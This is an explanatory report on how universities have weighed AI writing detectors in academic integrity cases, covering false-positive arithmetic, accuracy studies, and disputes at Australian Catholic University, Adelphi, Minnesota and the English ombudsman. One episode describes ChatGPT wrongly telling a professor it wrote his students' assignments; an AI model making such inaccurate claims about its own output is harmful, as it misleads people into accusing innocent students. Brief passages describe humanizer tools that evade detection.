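# How universities and educators have judged AI writing detectors in academic integrity cases

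## What can a detector score prove about one student's essay?

An AI detector is a program that estimates how much of a text an AI model wrote, or how probable it is that a model wrote it. Universities began to want one soon after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and students could get a passable essay in a minute. Many universities already had text-matching software to check for plagiarism. As the University of Regina explains to its staff, this software compares a submission with stored journal articles, web pages and earlier student papers. It then marks any text that appears in both.

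A plagiarism checker shows the source of each match, so the teacher can compare the source with the essay and see whether the student copied, quoted properly or merely used a stock phrase. The student can make the same comparison and argue back. An AI detector can't show a source, because a language model composes new text and there is no original to find. The University of Georgia's *Academic Honesty and Generative AI* attributes this limit to every AI detector. The teacher gets a percentage and some highlighted sentences. At the University of Melbourne, students see the report only if the instructor sends them a copy, according to the university's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection*.

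The most important AI detector in universities is Turnitin's. The American company, long known for text matching, added AI detection on 4 April 2023 to the reports that teachers already used. Turnitin (2023) said the feature reached more than 10,700 institutions and 2.1 million educators, who could use it without any extra steps. The score estimates how much of a document a model wrote, and the company said it could help teachers decide whether to review a submission further or talk with the student. Two months before the launch, Turnitin had announced that the detector caught 97% of AI-written text in its laboratory tests, with a false positive rate (the share of human writing that a detector labels as AI-written) below 1 in 100.

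A score of 40% refers to a portion of the text, not a 40% chance that the student cheated. Turnitin also told EdWeek Market Brief, in *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool*, that it flags text only when it is "98 percent sure". An earlier version of the University of Melbourne advice wrongly inferred from this that, when the tool marks 40% of an essay, it is 98% confident that the 40% is right. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that a figure like 98% may be a rescaled model score or a rank within some reference collection. To be a probability about this particular essay, it would also have to account for how common AI-written essays are.

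### From flag to appeal

Procedures differ, but a case usually starts when a teacher sees a detector score, or distrusts an essay and then runs it through a detector. The teacher compares the essay with the student's earlier work, checks the references and calls a meeting, where the student can explain how they produced the essay and show notes, drafts or the file's version history. Some universities hold a viva, an oral examination in which the student explains and defends the work. If doubts remain, an integrity officer or a panel decides the case and sets any penalty, from a rewrite to a zero to suspension. The student can then appeal inside the university and sometimes beyond it. In England and Wales, the last step is a complaint to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. Library Learning Space reports that one such complaint came from a student with autism who had received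 a zero after a panel found AI use, and who argued that the software was biased against their writing style. A few students go to court, as one did against Adelphi University in New York.

A university that accuses a student has to prove the charge, but in practice the burden can shift to the student. A detector score identifies no source text that the student could dispute, and the meeting easily turns into a request that the student prove authorship. Do (2026), who heads an education technology company, objects to this shift in the post *AI detectors and the fairness gap* and wants the burden kept off the accused.

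The university must show that the charge is more likely true than not, a standard known as the balance of probabilities or, in US codes, preponderance of the evidence. This is far below the criminal standard, but Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), written by a working group at a Canadian university that applies it, concludes that a detector score cannot meet it. The *Advisory* reasons partly that nobody can check the score against anything, and that Turnitin itself warns against using a score as the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student", a warning Idaho State University also passes on to its staff. Its remaining argument is statistical.

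### Why a 1% error rate is not a 1% chance of innocence

In a hypothetical example, a university collects 10,000 essays, 1,000 written by AI and 9,000 by students. Its detector correctly flags 85% of the AI essays, or 850. It has a false positive rate of 1%, so it also flags 90 of the student essays. About 10% of the 940 flagged essays are therefore by students who did their own work.

So 1% is the chance that an honest essay gets a flag, and 10% is the chance that a flagged student is innocent. A panel needs the 10%. The vendor's brochure prints the 1%. How far apart they lie depends on the false positive rate and on the base rate, the share of all submitted work that AI really wrote:

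| AI-written essays in 10,000 | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 850 | 90 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 850 | 360 | about 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 850 | about 1 | about 0.1% |
| 200 | 1% | 170 | 98 | about 37% |

If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of AI-written essays that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flagged students who are innocent is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*]. A flag multiplies the odds that AI wrote the essay by *s*/*f*, which is 85 in the first row of the table. This is strong evidence, and it turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 85 to 9. But where only 2% of essays are AI-written, the odds start at 1 to 49, and the same flag raises them only to 85 to 49.

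Schnell considers a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and AI writing. If 1% of essays are AI-written, only about 16% of its flags are correct, compared with 95% if half the essays are AI-written. Better software can't eliminate errors entirely, because some texts could have been written by either a person or an AI, and even an ideal detector would sometimes misjudge them.

On the arithmetic alone, a flag often meets the balance of probabilities. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and catches 85% of AI-written essays, a flagged essay is more likely AI-written than not once the base rate, the share of all essays that are AI-written, passes about 1.2%. The Mount Royal University advisory's "cannot" is therefore too strong if it is a claim about every detector and every class. Its better point is that the panel doesn't know the base rate. It cites a calculation by Bassett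 and colleagues in which a flag from a detector with a 1% false positive rate has anywhere from an under 50% to an over 95% chance of being correct, depending on how many students in the cohort used AI. A university that treated every flag in the first row of the table as proof would punish 90 innocent students along with 850 guilty ones, and nothing in the files would distinguish them. Vanderbilt University estimated that it would get about 750 false flags a year, as Do recounts, and Washington State University estimated almost 1,500 in one term, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026).

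### What the tests measured

The best-known test of AI detectors, and one of the oldest, is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). It ran seven detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays came from a Chinese educational forum and all dated from 2020 or earlier. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

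The researchers favoured an explanation based on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict a text's words. Writing with a smaller vocabulary has lower perplexity, as does machine-generated text. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged as AI-written fell to about 12%, so the essays looked more human to the detectors after AI had edited them.

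The seven detectors were Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, an OpenAI detector, Crossplag, GPTZero and ZeroGPT, as they stood in March 2023. Turnitin was not among them. Most of the seven ran on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and Liang and colleagues called their samples small. The result was a good reason for alarm at the time but is now out of date. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (November 2026) still calls detection unreliable, based on this study and another 2023 test, in which none of 14 tools reached 80% accuracy.

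Newer tests of the leading commercial products have produced very different results. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. Pangram, a newer commercial detector, wrongly flagged between 0% and 0.75% of the human passages, depending on genre, and missed at most 2% of the AI ones. GPTZero and Originality.AI stayed below 2.5% false positives in every genre. RoBERTa, a free detector trained on GPT-2 output, flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages. The design favored all four detectors because Jabarian and Imas tuned each one's threshold on the same passages they then scored. The genres (news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés) also included no student essays.

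Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 at their default thresholds. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages by 99 published writers. Originality.AI flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Zero out of 495 is impressive, but it is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 0.6%, which would mean 54 false flags in the invented example above.

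In the test closest to student work, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran detectors on real essays from applicants to an American master's programme. Three years of those essays were written before ChatGPT was available, so any flag on them is a false positive. GPTZero flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of them a year, counting only its high-confidence "AI" verdicts, and Pangram flagged 0.1% or fewer. They found no sign of a higher rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. This is the most direct evidence against applying the 61% figure to current products, at least for writers with enough English to apply to such a programme.

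Small error rates add up over many essays. In the same data, each applicant wrote at least five essays, and GPTZero falsely flagged at least one essay for 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants. A student writes far more than five essays in a degree. If the false-flag rate were 1% per essay and the errors were independent, a student who submitted 40 honest essays would have about a one in three chance of at least one false flag.

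Detectors vary too much to be trusted as a class. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. A teacher who checks an essay on the first free website they find may be using any of these detectors.

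None of these newer tests included Turnitin, the detector most universities had. According to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), the company says that it checked its false positive rate of under 1% on 800,000 older papers, and that the rate holds only for documents scoring above 20%. Since July 2024, Turnitin has shown an asterisk instead of any score below 20% because false positives are more common in that range. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* tells staff to use it only on pieces longer than 300 words and to be careful with assignments that call for formulaic prose. Turnitin can also miss AI-written text. The Mount Royal University advisory cites a 2024 test in which Turnitin's accuracy on such text was 50%, and 7.9% after simple disguises such as added spelling mistakes. A current independent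 test on student essays would be better evidence than all of these figures.

### Fully written, mixed and lightly edited text

The good results above mostly concern text written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, but a lot of student work is a mix of the two. When Isley and colleagues also counted Pangram's "mixed" verdict as a flag, its false positive rate on the pre-ChatGPT essays rose to between 1.4% and 2.8%, and the share of applicants with a false flag reached 11.9% in one year. A panel should therefore know whether an essay was flagged as AI-written or as mixed.

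In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used 642 published abstracts to test how Pangram and GPTZero handle AI editing. At a fixed threshold, neither detector flagged any of the originals from 2013–15. When an AI model wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram flagged over 97% and GPTZero about 85%. When the model only reworked the existing abstract, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% and GPTZero 38% to 49%.

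The authors count those last flags as a failure because many universities allow help with wording. But their prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting punctuation. If a course forbids AI rewriting, the flags were correct. The score cannot show whether the ideas were the student's, which is the whole dispute in many cases.

A low score doesn't clear a student either. After Karr and colleagues put the AI versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to escape detection, both detectors missed more than 96% of them. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against a different humanizer a year earlier, so detection seems to depend on which program the student uses. Imitating a writer's style can also help AI text escape detection. When Epoch AI gave models five samples of an author's prose to copy, the three detectors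 it tested missed 10% to 18% of the output.

### Can a teacher simply tell?

Some readers can identify AI-written text accurately. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles, half of them AI-written, to five people who often wrote with AI models. The majority vote was wrong on one article. Individually, the five mislabelled between 4% and 21% of the articles, and they judged between 1.3% and 12% of the human-written ones to be AI-written. One of them caught none of the articles written by a model that had been instructed to avoid the usual signs of AI writing.

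Four people with little experience of AI writing tools flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance, yet they reported high confidence. The five admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues did better. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would rate the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time, though the study relied on GPTZero to determine which essays were AI-written.

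A teacher marking alone is much more like a single reader of unknown skill than a panel of five readers voting. If the teacher has already seen the detector score, their feeling that the prose "sounds like AI" adds less evidence than it seems to. Bassett and colleagues, whom the Mount Royal University advisory also cites on this point, note that the supposed signs of AI prose are ordinary features of academic writing, and a flag makes a teacher more likely to see them as signs of guilt.

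### How much submitted work is AI-written?

The base rate, meaning the share of essays that are AI-written, is still missing, and the largest published estimates of it come from Turnitin. In its first months, the detector rated 3.3% of 65 million papers as at least 80% AI-written and 10.3% as at least 20% AI-written, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023). Education Week (2024) reported nearly the same shares a year later. The share at the 80% level then rose to 14.8% for October 2025 to February 2026 (Turnitin, 2026). A later Turnitin release, *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026), put universities in the United States at 19.4%, in Australia at 10.2% and in the United Kingdom at 9.8%.

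If a fifth of essays really are AI-written, the innocent share of flagged students in the invented example falls from 10% to about 4.5%. But the vendor's figures come from its own detector, and turning a flag count into a base rate means assuming the error rates in question. The detector version also changed between 2023 and 2025, so better detection may explain some of the rise. A survey avoids this circularity but relies on what students admit. Do cites one in which 12% of British undergraduates said in 2026 that they put AI text straight into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. That survey counts students rather than essays, and a national average doesn't give the rate in one seminar of twenty.

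A detector may correctly flag AI use that the rules allow. Turnitin found some AI writing in 53.6% of Australian submissions. In *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, Jha (2026) cautions that a high score can reflect use that the student disclosed. If a course permits AI help with phrasing and the student declared it, there is no misconduct case even if a score of 90% is accurate.

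## What happened when students were accused on the word of a machine?

One of the first accusations to make national news in the United States came from a professor at Texas A&M University-Commerce in May 2023. He put his students' final assignments into ChatGPT, which isn't an AI detector, and it replied that it had written them. KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* reports that he told graduating seniors that some of them would fail. The students protested, and he later backed down.

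ChatGPT could not check whether it had written an essay, because it couldn't search other people's conversations for a match. When asked whether it wrote a passage, a chatbot generates a plausible reply. The episode therefore shows a teacher misusing a chatbot, not how often AI detectors are wrong.

Some news articles reported that the seniors had failed and temporarily lost their diplomas. Texas A&M University-Commerce responded that nobody had failed the class or been unable to graduate because of the affair. Some students had a temporary "X", meaning incomplete, while the professor looked into their work. By then he had cleared several of them, one had admitted using ChatGPT, and several more had chosen to write a new assignment. The university had an interest in calming things down, but its statement is specific and fits KETR's account, in which the professor threatened to fail students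 and then relented. The one admission doesn't show that the method worked, since a chatbot that readily labels text as its own will sometimes be right by accident. Agreeing to a new assignment isn't a confession either, because a student who wants to graduate that month might agree to one without having cheated.

The university said it was also working to adopt AI detection tools. Students elsewhere were already being accused on the basis of such tools. In *It is too easy to falsely accuse a student of using AI*, the barrister Daniel Sokol (2023) described a first-year student in London whose 1,300-word film essay came back marked "AI-generated" that same May. Sokol wrote that her university condemned her solely on a Turnitin report and that she was innocent. He gave only the name "Emily" for the student and didn't name the university, so outsiders can't check the story.

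### Nearly 6,000 referrals at Australian Catholic University

Internal documents reported by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, show nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct across nine campuses of Australian Catholic University (ACU) in 2024 (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). About 90% of the cases concerned AI.

Other outlets exaggerated the story. A summary at the top of NDTV's *Australian University Caught Using AI To Wrongly Accuse Students Of Cheating* (2025) mistakenly puts the number of wrongful accusations at nearly 6,000. That figure covers referrals of every kind, including plagiarism cases unrelated to AI and cases against students who had cheated. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, told the ABC that the figures were "substantially overstated" even as a count of referrals, and that the university had dismissed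 about a quarter of all referrals after investigation.

The 1,500 dismissed cases, a quarter of the 6,000, don't show how many students were innocent. Some had nothing to do with AI, others may have been dismissed only because the evidence was thin, and the university may have found some innocent students guilty. ACU would not say how many students it had wrongly accused.

The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. Broadley said that about half of all confirmed breaches involved AI. If only 10% of the 6,000 referrals were about something else, those cases could have produced at most 600 confirmed breaches, and the AI cases about the same number. Together with the 1,500 dismissals, that makes at most about 2,700 cases, which leaves more than half of the referrals unaccounted for. Either the leaked numbers are wrong, as Broadley said, or many cases ended in some other way, perhaps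 with a warning or advice.

ACU and its students also disagree about how much weight Turnitin carried. Broadley said that the university immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI detector was the only evidence. Bergin, citing emails and other documents, reported that ACU regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The report marked one paramedic student's essay as 84% AI-written. When the student asked for further evidence, ACU sent a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. Both accounts could be partly true if staff opened cases on a score alone and the university later dismissed them. But the students whom the ABC interviewed said they had waited months to be cleared, which doesn't match Broadley's "immediately".

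Officers asked some students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had since ended. Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months while her transcript read "results withheld", and she believes this is partly why she missed out on a graduate post. She can't prove that, but an incomplete transcript puts a new nurse at a disadvantage when applying for jobs. An accusation can therefore do harm even when the university eventually reaches the right answer. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025, having known about its problems for more than a year.

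### Newby v Adelphi: a win on procedure

Orion Newby, who has autism, started at Adelphi University, a private university in New York, in August 2024 and had joined a support programme that provided tutors. In November he handed in a history essay that he had worked on with one of the tutors. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. According to Newsday, the professor also based the accusation on the writing itself, saying that it lacked the voice he associated with Newby "or any college student".

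The professor reported that Newby admitted when they met to using Grammarly, a writing assistant with generative features. Newby disputed this, maintaining that his only help with grammar had come from a tutor. The penalty was a plagiarism workshop, but a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. Newby's family sued, and his mother told Newsday that they had spent six figures on legal costs.

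In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding on 28 January 2026 and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. The ruling comes from the New York Supreme Court in Nassau County, which is a state trial court despite its name, so it is not a federal precedent. In such a case the judge decides whether the university acted arbitrarily or departed substantially from its own rules, not who wrote the essay.

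Marber started with an email that the professor had sent Newby the day after the official finding. The professor wrote that he had expected the integrity office to examine the file and reach its own decision, but its system seemed to treat students as responsible by default. He suggested that Newby write back, saying he had not used AI and wanted the office to keep looking. Newby's lawyers called the email a disavowal. Marber went less far, holding that it "at a minimum" undermined the charge and that the finding therefore had no valid basis. This is a generous reading, because the professor criticised the process and was kind to Newby but never wrote that he had changed his mind about the essay.

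The other grounds are firmer. Adelphi's code of conduct entitles an accused student to an adviser of their choice, and Newby had none. The university replied that a separate academic integrity code governed his case, but Marber found nothing in the conduct code that exempted plagiarism. The integrity officer also failed to consider results Newby's parents had obtained from two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, which both rated the essay as human-written. The officer who issued the finding also decided the appeal. He wrote that a group of faculty had reviewed the report, but in Marber's view the arrangement made the right of appeal meaningless.

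Marber did not decide whether Turnitin was right about the essay, and did not need to. Newby's suit had argued that the tool was "not sufficiently accurate" for a finding of AI use, while Adelphi had called it "reliable, accurate and an important tool". CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* nevertheless reported that the court had found that Newby did not use AI. That may well be true, but no court has found it. The two contrary scores don't settle the question either. One detector gave 100% and two gave 0%, so at least one was badly wrong. Marber's point was that a university that accepts its own software's score must also consider the student's scores.

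Adelphi told Newsday that it was evaluating the decision. No report of an appeal has appeared since.

### Yang: expelled on the judgement of human readers

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, lost far more than Newby and has so far also lost in court. On 5 August 2024 he took an eight-hour written exam that allowed course materials but banned AI tools. According to the law firm LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), the faculty who graded the exam thought the answers were unlike his earlier writing and noticed ideas that the course had not covered. They entered the questions into ChatGPT and found near-identical examples and phrasing in its answers. The Minnesota Daily reported that the graders were struck by an acronym that did not appear in the preparatory reading.

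Yang, who is not a native English speaker, told the paper that he used ChatGPT to check his grammar but had decided against using it for the exam. According to TechSpot, a homework assignment he had submitted a year earlier still contained the instruction "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai". The university gave him a warning for it.

After a hearing in November 2024, a panel of faculty and students voted five to nil to expel Yang. The expulsion ended his student immigration status and therefore his right to stay in the country. Yang has challenged the decision in several venues. The federal court in Minnesota dismissed his civil rights suit on 31 October 2025, finding that he had received detailed notice of the charge, help from an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an internal appeal. It also found his procedural claims premature because he had not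 exhausted his remedies under state law. The dismissal was without prejudice, so he can sue again, and there has been no report of a federal appeal.

On 2 February 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld Yang's expulsion, as Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*. The hearing panel had admitted an AI-probability score over Yang's objection but did not rely on it. It pointed instead to the graders' ability to recognise AI-written work, irrelevant sources and missing citations, and inconsistencies in his testimony. The court decided that this was substantial evidence, which is a lower bar than deciding afresh that he cheated.

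Yang complained to a state tribunal that the university had broken data protection law by giving his material to ChatGPT and an AI detector. The tribunal's judge, McKenzie (2025), replied in *Order of Dismissal* that Yang had cited no law against using AI software to investigate dishonesty.

Steptoe, another law firm, compares the cases and sensibly advises universities to treat a flag as a lead to follow up and to let students challenge the detector's reliability. The difference in procedure explains the court results at least as well as the difference between human judgement and software. Yang had months of notice, an advocate and a hearing where he could question witnesses, while Newby had a meeting with his professor and an exchange of emails. If Adelphi had given Newby an adviser and a separate appeal officer, and someone had read his evidence, the university might have won with the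 same Turnitin score.

The graders' evidence also has problems that detectors have. A well-prepared candidate and a chatbot will often give similar answers to the same exam question, because both draw on the standard literature. To judge how much the resemblance meant, the panel needed to know how closely other candidates' answers matched ChatGPT's. Neither LCW nor Brown mentions such a comparison. When Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers at the hearing, the chair stopped him, saying that the panel does not create new evidence. That rule is normal for a hearing, but it excluded a test that could have helped either side. Still, Yang could see the matching phrases and dispute each one.

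### What the English and Welsh ombudsman looks for

In July 2025 the ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), published guidance on AI cases and summaries of five complaints. Under the OIA's *Casework Note*, the university bears the burden of proof and should give the student all the relevant evidence, including detector reports. Decision-makers should understand what detection software can and can't do, weigh its results against other evidence, and consider whether they are holding a disability or a second language against the student. If they hold a viva, they should allow for the time that has passed since the student wrote the work. The OIA says it still receives few complaints about AI, perhaps because students who get a light penalty or some training have little reason to complain.

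The student with autism who thought the software was biased against their writing won. According to the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, the panel had looked beyond the detector score by engaging with the essay and comparing it with the student's other work. But it had not shared all of that other work with the student or properly considered the student's plans and notes. The OIA asked the university to reconsider, and the university then found no misconduct. This is the clearest reversal on the merits in any of these cases, and the university reached it by reviewing evidence it already had.

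A viva can also be poorly conducted. In another complaint, Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework, and the university called the student to a viva without sharing its evidence beforehand. The examiners tested knowledge of the subject but never asked how the student had produced the work. The OIA upheld the complaint because the university had relied on the viva alone. In a further case, a panel believed that a student had admitted to translating and paraphrasing with AI, but the OIA found that the transcript showed the student talking about using Google to look up synonyms. The finding of AI use was overturned for lack of evidence, while a separate finding of collusion, based on excessive help from another person, stood.

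Invented references seem like much better evidence than a detector score because anyone can check whether a source exists. One university gave them great weight when a postgraduate's essay had a high Turnitin score and references that led nowhere. The student blamed muddled notes and produced the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university had not explained why it rejected this account, so the OIA invited it to settle, and the university agreed to reconsider the case. Whether or not the student's explanation was true, a panel that is given drafts has to explain why they did not persuade it.

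The complaint that failed came from a student who received a zero for a dissertation. The student had not acknowledged their AI use on the university's declaration form, but told the examiners about it in a viva. They complained that the university had given them no credit for honesty. The OIA rejected the complaint, noting that the university had considered the student's notes and replies, and that a previous misconduct case had drawn the student's attention to the rules (*AI and academic misconduct*, 2025).

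The OIA chose these five cases for their lessons, so the proportion of students who won doesn't show how often universities get it wrong. None of its decisions depended on finding that a detector had made an error. Like Marber, the OIA examined how the university had reached its conclusion, and a student who did use AI can win if that process was flawed.

### The effect on accused students

Researchers have trouble finding accused students because misconduct cases are confidential. In a 2024 survey about plagiarism, the Australian academics Curtis and White asked 771 students at two universities whether they had ever faced a formal investigation, and only 22 had (*New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, 2026). More than half of those 22 reported extremely severe anxiety during the process, a level found in about 2% of the general population,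 and half reported severe symptoms of depression. Three scored in the normal range. One student, whose case took about six weeks, moved back home because they could no longer function.

The study covers misconduct allegations in general, so some of the 22 will have faced a plagiarism charge with no detector involved, and some may have been guilty. They were also describing their feelings from memory. Curtis and White compared them with more than 1,000 students who had not been investigated, and are confident that the allegations were the most likely cause of the distress. That seems right, though the study did not measure how anxious these same students were beforehand. With 22 people, the percentages could easily shift by twenty points. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that an investigation does a student no harm if it ends in acquittal, which a university has to assume if it opens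 cases on weak evidence and relies on the process to sort them out.

The evidence on AI accusations in particular is mostly testimony. In *Accused*, Gorichanaz (2023) analysed 49 Reddit posts by students whose teachers had accused them of using ChatGPT, along with the replies. Most said they were innocent. Nobody could verify this, and people who feel wronged are more likely to post, so the sample can't show how common false accusations are. It is better evidence of how students respond. They gathered evidence and planned their arguments as if for a trial, and they disagreed about what counted as cheating. Many also wrote about trust, and about teachers who seemed to believe the software over the student.

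Many students who have never been accused now worry about being falsely flagged too. In a YouGov poll reported in Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026), three-quarters of British students who use AI said they felt stressed about this. Studiosity, which sells study support to universities, paid for the poll. The figure also excludes students who don't use AI, who have the most reason to resent being flagged.

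## Why have some universities switched detectors off, and why do some staff object?

On 16 August 2023, four months after Turnitin launched its AI detector, Vanderbilt University in Tennessee announced that it would disable the tool "for the foreseeable future". Other universities gave most of the same reasons in later announcements.

Some complaints concern the launch of Turnitin's AI detector. Turnitin gave its customers less than 24 hours' notice, and Vanderbilt could not switch the feature off. Colorado State and other members of Unizin, a university consortium, avoided it by asking Turnitin to put them on a "suppression list", according to Colorado State's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool*. Vanderbilt was able to switch the feature off by August, so these complaints explain its distrust of the company better than they explain its decision to disable the detector.

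Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin would not say how the detector worked, except that it looks for patterns common in AI writing. A university can reasonably use a method it doesn't understand if independent tests have established how often it fails. The closest Vanderbilt came to citing such tests was a Washington Post trial in which the detector flagged an innocent student, and the error rate in Vanderbilt's announcement came from Turnitin.

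The best-known number in the announcement applies that rate to the 75,000 papers Vanderbilt had submitted in 2022. At 1%, the detector could have wrongly flagged 750 of them. This figure assumes that students wrote every paper themselves, which is nearly true for 2022, since ChatGPT came out at the end of November, but becomes less true every year. If AI wrote a fifth of the papers, the same rate would give 600 false flags. The University of Melbourne cites a Turnitin white paper from that August with a rate of 0.7%, which would lower Vanderbilt's original figure to 525.

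Five hundred wrong flags a year is still a lot, but a flag isn't an accusation. A teacher may compare the paper with the student's earlier essays, see that they read the same way and do nothing. Vanderbilt cited press reports of false accusations elsewhere but didn't say how many flags its own teachers had acted on. It also didn't estimate how many AI-written papers the detector would have caught, so its figure of 750 wrong flags can't be weighed against the tool's benefit.

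Vanderbilt cited a Stanford article as evidence of bias against non-native writers, but the study it described, by Liang and colleagues, had not tested Turnitin. Vanderbilt also worried about privacy if staff put student work into other companies' detectors, whose data policies it didn't know. That is a good reason not to replace Turnitin's detector with a rival, but it doesn't justify turning Turnitin's off and could even be a reason to leave it on.

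### Washington State and its faculty

Washington State University kept the detector until February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, its vice provost, Davis (2026), repeated Vanderbilt's calculation with newer numbers. The university ran 148,547 pieces of work through Turnitin in autumn 2024, so a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. That estimate assumes students wrote everything themselves, which was much less safe to assume by then, but if AI wrote a tenth of the work, there would still be about 1,340.

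Unlike Vanderbilt, Davis also had results from real cases. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector result. The boards did not find that these students had written their own work, and some may not have. Davis did not give the number of cases, so the 33% could be ten students or several hundred. It is still the most useful figure in any of these announcements because it measures the outcomes of accusations, not just how detectors classified essays.

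Another of Davis's reasons was that only instructors see the report, so a student can't raise a problem before the instructor does. Sending the student a copy would partly solve this. Showing everyone their score before the deadline would be riskier, since a student who had used AI could keep editing until the score dropped.

WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* sets out many instructors' objections to losing the detector and the Senate's reply. Washington State cancelled it mid-semester without warning or consulting the Senate. The university already prohibited using the detector as the sole basis for a charge, so the cancellation memo seemed to justify the decision by citing a use that was already banned. Some instructors had found the tool useful for deciding which work to examine more closely, for example by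 comparing a flagged essay with the student's earlier writing. Online and writing-heavy courses could not easily move to supervised work, and the university offered them no replacement. The instructors also noticed that Washington State was buying more AI products and encouraging their use while removing the one tool meant to catch misuse.

The Senate accepted that the timing was due to the subscription coming up for renewal, but agreed that staff should have had more notice. Its answers on the other points were less complete. Instructors had asked what data supported the memo's claim of growing student distress, how the university had collected it and how representative it was. The Senate answered that complaints reached the university's conduct office and were "concerning". On replacement tools, Davis pointed to discussions in two university groups.

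The instructors were right to defend following up a flag privately, because the student loses nothing if the teacher finds no other evidence and drops the matter. But some of their colleagues were clearly sending in cases with no evidence beyond a score. The university could have told its conduct office to reject such cases on arrival, an option Davis doesn't discuss. That would have spared those students a hearing and let everyone else keep the tool.

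### Accuracy, cost and trust

The decisions of 2023 were mostly about accuracy. University of British Columbia's *Winter 2023 Update* (2023) confirmed in August that the university would not enable Turnitin's detector. Nobody had independently evaluated Turnitin's claims, and the university expected that a detector trained on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 text would not keep up with new language models. It also stressed that instructors had no source to check a flag against. The university left open whether it would adopt a detector once it had confidence in one.

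Oregon State University switched off Turnitin's AI detector on 13 September after several months of use. Its *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* (2023) reports that false positives were "particularly prevalent" among students whose first language was not English. Unlike the study Vanderbilt relied on, this report is about Turnitin itself, but Oregon State published no figures with it. Baylor University let the feature lapse that December, citing "too much uncertainty", mainly over accuracy, in its *Turnitin AI Expiration*. Unlike Washington State, Baylor consulted its Faculty Senate first.

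These universities also took each other's decisions into account. Baylor noted that its decision matched those of comparable institutions. Montclair State University's *Automatic Detection of AI Writing* cites Vanderbilt, Michigan State, Northwestern and the University of Texas at Austin as precedents for switching off its own detector in November 2023. In 2026, Davis listed six universities, including Michigan State. The decisions therefore can't all be counted as independent tests of the detectors.

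The University of Waterloo, in Canada, tested Turnitin's AI detector. Its technology staff found the benefits inconclusive and saw the detector label human writing as 100% AI-generated "in more than one instance". The university's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) concludes that the tool, which was billed in US dollars, wasn't worth the money given these results and published research on unreliability and bias. Waterloo didn't publish the price or the size of the test. It also told staff that no product on the market could effectively identify AI text. Results published by Jabarian and Imas the same year contradict this, at least for text written entirely by AI.

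By 2025 universities were talking more about trust. Australian Catholic University dropped the tool in March. The University of Cape Town (2025) followed from 1 October, arguing that continued use of the scores "risks compromising student trust and academic fairness". But the technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck, quoted in *UCT scraps flawed AI detectors* (Mashinini, 2025), thought detectors were acceptable for basic screening, though too unreliable to be conclusive. The Washington State instructors held a similar view.

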